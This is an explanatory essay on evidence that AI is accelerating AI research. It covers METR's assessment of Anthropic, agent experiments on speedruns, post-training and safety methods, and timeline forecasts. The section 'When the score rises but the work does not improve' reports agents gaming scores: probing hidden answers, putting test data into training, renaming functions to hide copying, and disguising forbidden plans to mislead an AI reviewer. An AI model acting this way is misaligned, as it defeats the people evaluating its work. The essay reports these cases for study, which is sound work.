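Unreleased models matter to the estimate because a single good model can look like a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models also lie above the old trend, which makes that explanation less plausible and raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected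 to find much acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but says other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff at Anthropic did not agree on AI's share. One researcher there thought hiring was the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

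A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because of large-scale training of reasoning by reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents. In this training, a model tries many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced it in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

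This explanation fits the public scores well, because each company seems to have sped up only once, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is about why progress was still fast a year later. Outsiders can't tell from the slope which explanation is right, because better training methods and help from AI could both produce the same straight line. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for favouring the AI explanation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

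Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the rate of model improvement, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than two. Training a better model depends on computing power and on better methods:

effective computing power = training computing power × gain from better methods

If progress is the product of computing power and methods, their growth rates add. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress. For the overall rate of progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before. If methods supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

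Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of finding methods grows with the square root of researchers' output. Tripling the rate then takes 9 times the output. The table applies the same assumptions to other figures, with computing power and methods each supplying half of the earlier progress.

| Increase in researchers' output | Improvement in methods | Improvement in models |
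|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

A company could therefore double what every researcher produces and see its models improve only about 20% faster. Cotra estimates a 4- to 9-fold increase in output, allowing for some uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. She raises this to perhaps 10-fold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new one takes more work.

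She notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls. But squaring magnifies every error, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Under the table's assumptions, METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to an increase in output of 1.4 to 23 times, and almost any answer the staff gave would have fallen within that range. The calculation is more useful as a warning that researchers' output can increase a lot while models improve only modestly.

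### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

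METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. It also disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access, and criticising them could endanger it. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

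The missing details about bottlenecks matter for judging what could stop automation. According to Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. This fits Anthropic's own measurement, in which Claude led 26% of the work but did none of it autonomously.

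The two findings are compatible because people were still doing the parts that AI couldn't do, and those parts had not yet become slow enough to stop the acceleration. Davidson (2026) argues similarly about chips in *Updates from METR report*. If AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress, a shortage of chips for experiments did not prevent that, which counts against the strictest view, that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. But Davidson always thought it more plausible that chips would become the limit later, and a twofold acceleration can't rule that out.

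METR was also looking for limits on how fast models improve at well-specified tasks. Difficulty in choosing what to work on, or in defining a good result, might hold back other work without slowing that kind of improvement much. METR's conclusion that no bottleneck is visible over the next year is therefore stronger evidence about chips and data than about task specification. People outside METR cannot see how it reached that conclusion.

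### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

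METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below this estimate than above it, but could plausibly be above 2. METR used one of the private version's indicators to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

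Neither party could distinguish 1.97 from 2 with the available data, since reasonable changes in method move METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. The number 2 attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

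The August statement and METR's estimate also use different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier progress. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is still less than 2.

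So METR's central guesses in November don't contradict what Anthropic wrote in August, if it is read carefully. METR complained that the public wording hid how close to the line Anthropic thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

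### Measuring research with benchmarks

METR's assessment doesn't establish that benchmark gains lead to faster research, because METR measured the company's progress with AECI, which is itself built from benchmark scores. Models became better at benchmark tasks, researchers used them, and the company's measured progress sped up. The public evidence therefore shows only that better benchmark results were followed by faster growth in benchmark results.

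The acceleration is still a real finding, because AECI measures the performance of finished models, and a company can't make a model better at difficult programming and mathematics just by writing more code. But the index can't show whether newer models are also improving faster at work that has no clear score. METR warns that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or another model can grade, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

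A measure that doesn't use benchmark tasks would help. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Companies often express it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between at each step. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures in November and argued that companies should use such figures as a shared measure of progress.

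*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that perplexity fell by about 2% a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 14% a year after that. The yearly fall in the logarithm of perplexity grew sevenfold, from about 0.022 to about 0.156. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample from OpenAI's codebase.

This looks like a much larger acceleration than METR found at Anthropic, but AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. Around March 2026 it released a model that combined two years of accumulated research, and it then had plenty of unused computing power to train larger ones. On this account, progress caught up after people fixed an old problem. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks any other explanation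 should have to be more convincing.

Loss also misses a lot of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127.

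In 2026, OpenAI's language-modeling loss began to fall much faster, but two indices based on benchmarks stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that these differences could hide an improvement in the underlying model.

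Even if the two kinds of measure agreed, neither could show whether AI is speeding up the open-ended part of research. Predicting text is itself a well-specified task, because a program scores the model's predictions against text that already exists. A model can therefore become better at predicting OpenAI's code without becoming better at deciding what code OpenAI needs. But if most of the work of building a better model consists of tasks with clear scores, companies may be able to go much faster before the open-ended part matters.

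## Can AI research speed up using only tasks that are easy to check?

AI research could speed up a lot even if agents never learn to choose problems or decide what counts as success, as long as companies can get most of their progress from work that has a score. The contract team, for example, could have agents make its training code faster, so that the same chips train more models. It could have agents test hundreds of data mixes instead of debating which one to test. Or it could set up a model to grade answers about contracts the way the researchers would, and have agents work on raising the grade.

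Agents have beaten people on some measure in all three ways: by optimising something people can already measure, by running many small trials instead of relying on good choices, and by working towards a score that stands in for a vague aim.

### Optimising what people can measure

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one version, contestants can change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training) and related settings, but not the model or the data. The winner reaches a fixed loss in the fewest training steps.

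In May 2026, two agents worked on this version for two weeks and did about 10,000 training runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents could read other contestants' published methods and relied heavily on them. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

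By August, people had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested how close 18 models could get to that record from a 3,290-step baseline, this time without internet access. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap, reaching 2,726 steps in about nine days. GPT-5.5, one of the two models from May, closed 8%.

A result counted only if it beat a slightly stricter target on average across eight training runs, whose random seeds the agent could not change. The best agents repeated borderline experiments and retested old ideas whenever the rest of their method changed. They were more careful to account for chance than Fable 5.1 was in TasteVal, perhaps because the eight-run rule left little to gain from luck.

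Fable 5 cut the number of training steps by 17%. If a saving of that size carried over to large models, and each step took no longer, a company could train 1.2 times as many models on the same chips. Four such savings combined would roughly double the number. But the contest is scored on steps, not time, so an optimizer that takes longer per step can still win. Prime Intellect is not convinced that the methods would work at scale, and found nothing fundamentally new among them. It also cites a similar test in which agents had only 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

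### Replacing choices with trials

Agents with poor judgement can make up for it by testing more ideas. If each idea works with probability q, and the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table gives invented examples.

| | Chance that each idea works | Independent ideas tested | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher with good judgement | 10% | 10 | 65% |
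| Agents with cheap tests | 1% | 200 | 87% |
| Agents whose 200 ideas are really versions of 20 | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| Agents that need a large training run for each test | 1% | 10 | 10% |

The best evidence that trials can replace choices comes from research at Anthropic on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

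PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, its PGR is 0.5.

The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, shared their findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' method would be right 65% of the time and the agents' method 79%.

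This comparison favours the agents, which had far more working time, could invent methods as well as tune them, and could check their score as often as they liked. Still, their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data after some adjustment to its settings. Another method worked on mathematics but not on code.

The gains did not carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly. The agents could try many methods in the original experiment because each training run took less than two hours, but a company can't run thousands of trials on its largest models.

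The agents also did much better when people gave each one a different direction, because otherwise they soon concentrated on a few similar ideas. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste or "just diversity".

### Turning a vague aim into a score

Companies want post-training to produce a useful assistant, but nobody can measure usefulness directly. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) replaces this aim with seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, creative writing and health advice. An AI model grades the writing and health answers. An agent gets one of the benchmarks, one chip, ten hours and a small model that has had no post-training.

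In March 2026, models trained by the best agent scored 23.2 on average. The developers' own released versions of those models scored 51.1, and the untrained models scored 18.1 when shown a few examples first. But agents sometimes beat the developers on a single skill. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on function calling (writing exact commands for other software). Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had to make it good at many things at once.

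The gap has since narrowed. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's version of one of the four small models scored 36.5, compared with 44.8 for the developer's version. On creative writing, Sol's version scored only 13.6, compared with 49.2 for the developer's. Opus 4.8's version reached 37.2 on writing and beat the developer's on health advice, so agents can make progress even when another model grades the results.

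OpenAI gave a real example in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls Sol the company's best model yet for accelerating AI research and reports that it scored 57.9 on an internal set of research tasks, compared with 41.7 for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the configuration Sol used to post-train Luna already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it and ran the job, which Liu thought would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

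Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention the work on Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a more ambitious experiment. Agents running Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each of ten faults in a small model, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero however well it did on the others, so agents could not neglect any of them. For all ten faults,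 the winning method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help, although human directions did help in the weak-to-strong experiment.

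Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. An AI auditor scored the model's behaviour in conversations. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best version scored 65%, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Good behaviour is a very vague aim, so this is the strongest evidence that a model's judgement can substitute for a precise specification. However, Sonnet was trying to raise this score, so some of the gain may reflect fitting the audit rather than better behaviour.

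### Who wrote the scores?

In each case people had already done most of the specification.

| Work | Who specified success | What they had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Keller Jordan, who created the contest, and the company that ran the agents | That fewer steps on a small model are worth having, and what rules out luck |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The researchers who ran the experiment | Which data and models can represent people supervising smarter AI |
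| Post-training small models | The benchmark's designers, using existing tests | Which skills make an assistant useful, and how much each counts |
| Post-training Luna | OpenAI's staff, through the configuration Sol adapted | What the finished model should be able to do |
| Reducing ten faults | The researchers, using public benchmarks and AI graders | Which faults matter, and how much other ability a model may lose |

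Once someone has defined a score, thousands of agents can use it, so specification is a much smaller share of the work than if a researcher had to explain every experiment. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in AI safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Scored research tasks can also be used to train models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks for models to attempt and learn from. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, suggests rewarding a model whenever it beats the last speedrun record. Agents trained this way should improve fastest at research that already has a score.

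### When the score rises but the work does not improve

Designers often have to fix their scoring methods because agents find ways to cheat. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed the weak model they were supposed to learn from. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

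The best agent in the March post-training test was also caught cheating most often, in 12 of 84 runs. It sometimes put test questions into its training data and presented them as new examples. It once renamed functions to hide the copying, according to Rank and colleagues.

Using a model as the judge creates another problem, because searching for high grades also favors work that the judge overrates. Suppose each grade is the true quality of the work plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The best-graded of 1,000 attempts will have a grade about 4.6 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 points above average. Searching still helps here because the errors are random, but a real judge may have a consistent bias. If it gives higher grades to confident answers about contracts, agents can raise their grades by making every answer more confident,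 even if accuracy falls.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a winning method. Other AI models detected the cheating, so the true number could be higher, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents more intent on reward might evade detection.

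A score can also fail without any cheating. In the same experiment, a statistical rule rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities. The winning methods reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the rule allowed it. If the methods had no real effect on this ability, and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would drop by chance only about once in a thousand times. The contract team had to decide how much harm to short answers was acceptable. In this experiment the rule set a similar limit, and it may have allowed more harm than the researchers would have chosen.

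### Is work with a score enough?

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to make AI systems faster and more efficient, but not to produce broad or explosive progress. They think new bottlenecks may appear as old ones disappear. For example, few people foresaw how much AI companies would need good training tasks and new power supplies. If they are right, efficiency will improve much faster than abilities that nobody can score, and the overall speedup will level off. They acknowledge that open-ended research may not be necessary for self-improving AI.

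Other sceptics think discovering new paradigms matters more than improving current methods. If much more capable AI needs a new paradigm, and only much more capable AI could discover one, then progress will stall once current methods can't be improved any further, however quickly agents optimise them.

Optimists reply that published research contains many neglected ideas, and that automated search should eventually produce a major new method by combining them or testing them on modern hardware. The speedruns give each side some support, since agents made large gains by recombining known ideas but found nothing fundamentally new.

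Agents may not need to do whole projects to speed up AI research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can instead automate parts of a researcher's day, such as writing code from instructions, looking for bugs and watching experiments. Companies can score how well models do these tasks, or train models to imitate what their researchers type. Training a model to recognise good ideas is harder, because evidence of whether an idea was good is rare and comes long after someone has the idea.

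If this argument is right, research should speed up while agents are still poor at doing it alone. That seems to have happened in 2026, when METR found faster progress at Anthropic even though agents had failed both shadow evaluations that summer. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and Narayanan also expect rapid gains, so it is consistent with both views.

They differ more clearly about work that has no score. Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will give people more time for vague ones. A researcher who now spends one day a week choosing problems and interpreting results could spend all five days on that work if agents did the rest. If the work is limited by researchers' time, it should speed up too, even if agents never learn to do it. If it depends more on rare insight or on waiting for large experiments, five days a week may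 achieve little more than one day does.

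## How do forecasts account for work that benchmarks miss?

No benchmark is a good measure of how fast AI is improving at choosing problems or judging vague results, so forecasters have to make an assumption about that work to predict when AI research will be automated. They can build the assumption into the benchmark score they count as good enough, add a separate delay for each thing the benchmark leaves out, or treat research taste as a skill with its own rate of progress.

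The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has tried all of these. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

The simplest method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, until it reaches a length that seems sufficient. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this method to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has engineers.

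They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumed that the horizon would double every 4.5 months. The time to a threshold is then

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Jurkovic thought a horizon of about a month and a half of work (240 hours) would be enough. Lifland required ten years of work (20,000 hours), partly because METR's tasks give agents better feedback than real work does and the people METR timed were not the best in their fields. The formula gives 45 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 73 for Lifland's. They used the same data and trend, so the gap of more than two years comes entirely from their judgement of how METR's tasks differ from real work.

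Making the required horizon ten times longer adds about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That delays the date by 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by 23 months if it doubles every seven. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is only about 14 doublings, or a little over five years at 4.5 months each.

The forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on the threshold. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the horizon would reach Lifland's threshold in 37 months instead of 73, and would exceed any length within 45 months. They argued that someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. A reader of Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* objects that junior programmers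 can finish a feature in a few weeks without being able to guide a million-line project for years.

The full model also let AI speed up its own development, which brought both authors' median dates forward to 2027.

### Adding time for each gap

Lifland put more weight on a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which accounts explicitly for the work that benchmarks miss. It starts from the point when AI's score on five of the RE-Bench tasks roughly matches what the best human could do in eight hours. The forecasters then estimated how much more progress it would take to get from that AI to a superhuman coder. The table gives their median estimates in months, including those from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

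| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change files that total more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
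| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Work 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as there are engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the forecasters failed to think of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The delays can be added together because each milestone includes all the earlier ones. The sum of the medians is only a guide, since each estimate has a long upper tail, which makes the median of the total higher. The estimates are also in months of progress at the 2024 rate. If help from AI made progress twice as fast on average, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 21 calendar months.

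The "feedback loops" row covers work that is hard to specify. Lifland first guessed that agents would lose 1 to 18 months of progress if they could no longer score many attempts and keep the best. He guessed that this loss was only 5–50% of the full gap between tasks with such feedback and truly vague work, and that an AI that could already run month-long projects would have 10–50% of the gap left. The geometric means of these ranges give a loss of about 4 months, a full gap of about 27 months, and about 6 months left for that AI.

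All of these inputs are guesses, and Lifland's 80% range for the result was 0.8 to 45 months. The upper end would raise the sum from 42.5 months to over 80. Jurkovic checked the guess against METR's data and found that success on messier tasks trailed success on cleaner ones by 7 to 15 months, but he still chose a median of 3 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others. FutureSearch expected a larger gap. It noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts, and that an AI inside a company would have to satisfy dozens of people whose aims are unclear and keep changing.

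Lifland also said that progress on easily checked benchmark tasks had repeatedly surprised forecasters, while the effects on real work had been smaller than they expected. AI might keep improving at easily checked tasks by trying many things and keeping what works, but that method would help much less with vague tasks. The number doesn't include this doubt.

In an online discussion of the forecast, a critic argued that METR's tasks are well specified, with tests mostly written already, so AI could reach a year-long horizon on them without being able to do research. A researcher who had compared METR's trend with trends on other benchmarks agreed that this was still a concern and said forecasters needed data from real AI research. But the researcher added that if AI beat people on a wide enough range of tasks to cut human labour to a tenth, it would be strange for research to remain unautomated.

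Even if all seven delays are right, they only predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, and that system must be able to carry out experiments but not choose them. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company, but their definition did not require it. So the forecast doesn't cover the contract team's decision to investigate long documents.

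### Treating taste as a separate skill

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) includes research taste directly. In the model, better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. The model first extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will automate all coding, then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researcher's taste. AI already does part of the coding before it is fully automated, and how much this speeds up research depends on the computing power available for experiments.

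These changes delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by three to five years compared with the *AI 2027* model. Of the five-year difference, about two years came from expecting less help from partly automated research, and about one from including the computing power needed for experiments. Most of the rest came from expecting slower growth in chips and staff and from new estimates of the time-horizon trend.

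Once AI has automated all of the research, better taste might keep accelerating progress without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI's contribution to the speed of research first doubles in 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months. If each takes 0.7 times as long, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and all later doublings would fit within 40 months of the start unless something else stopped them. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling took longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster.

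The model's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves. Nobody had measured this well when the model came out, so the forecasters used data on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills.

Kwa's version of the model, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, has only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This threshold treats automation as a matter of degree, so people may still be doing some of the work when AI reaches it. If the remaining 1% is measured by how long the work originally took, Amdahl's law would still allow research to go up to 100 times faster.

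By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that perhaps no finite horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to full automation of coding. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at leading companies. A speedup of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 at full automation. The speedup minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation of coding in May 2028.

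Forecasts based on how much AI speeds up real work don't need a separate allowance for vague requests and missing context, because the speedup already reflects them. But the estimate of the current speedup came partly from staff surveys, which may exaggerate it, and a trend in coding doesn't account for research taste.

### What happens if TasteVal's trend continues?

TasteVal, which tests how efficiently AI models choose experiments, provided a measurement of taste for the AI Futures Model. Under Kokotajlo's settings, taste doubled for about every 8 points an AI model gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn found that it had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. They ran 10,000 simulations of the AI Futures Model with that figure.

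| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive because it assumes that the recent trend will continue throughout the forecast, and that the parts of taste they did not measure, including choosing problems, will improve equally fast. It also assumes that a rate measured on one chip, with quick and reliable scores, applies to large experiments at leading companies. If choosing problems improves more slowly, the forecast is too early.

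The measured rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo had assumed. The data are more consistent with faster progress in taste but don't rule out the original settings.

The same trend gives a less clear result in the economic model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. In that model, algorithmic progress sustains itself if each point on Epoch's index raises research effort by more than about 15%, but reported productivity gains imply only about 9%. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, adding the improvement in taste makes progress self-sustaining under most of the plausible settings if AI directs every experiment. If a third of research spending still goes to people and experiments take more than about 30%, progress isn't self-sustaining under any of those settings.

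### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic then gave forecasters new evidence about the whole research process. It implied that AI was multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most optimistic in the group, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of such a system before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

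They compared several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a simplified model of taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
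| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations in which AI now multiplies progress by 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the simulations must also match a smaller effect, 1.2, in May 2026. Most of the other methods don't include any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from Anthropic or from METR's assessment of it. METR said it would not be surprised if progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, or by as much as 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, progress without AI would have sped up by a factor of 1.06 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so AI's own effect would be a factor of about 1.2 (1.3/1.06) to 2.1 (3/1.4). The extrapolation of Anthropic's ratings also extends to a level of autonomy that none of the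 company's work had reached in August.

The assumption about taste is harder to check. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is plausible for designing experiments, where Opus 5.5 beat TasteVal's experts. It is much less certain for choosing problems, and METR's estimate can't confirm or rule it out because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

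Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors. They investigated why their earlier model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

### Longer forecasts and past errors

FutureSearch, which had made its own estimates for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coding in 2033. Schwarz reports in *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast* that Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In the table of gaps, FutureSearch and Lifland differed most on vague work and unforeseen obstacles, for which FutureSearch allowed a total of 33 months and Lifland 11.5.

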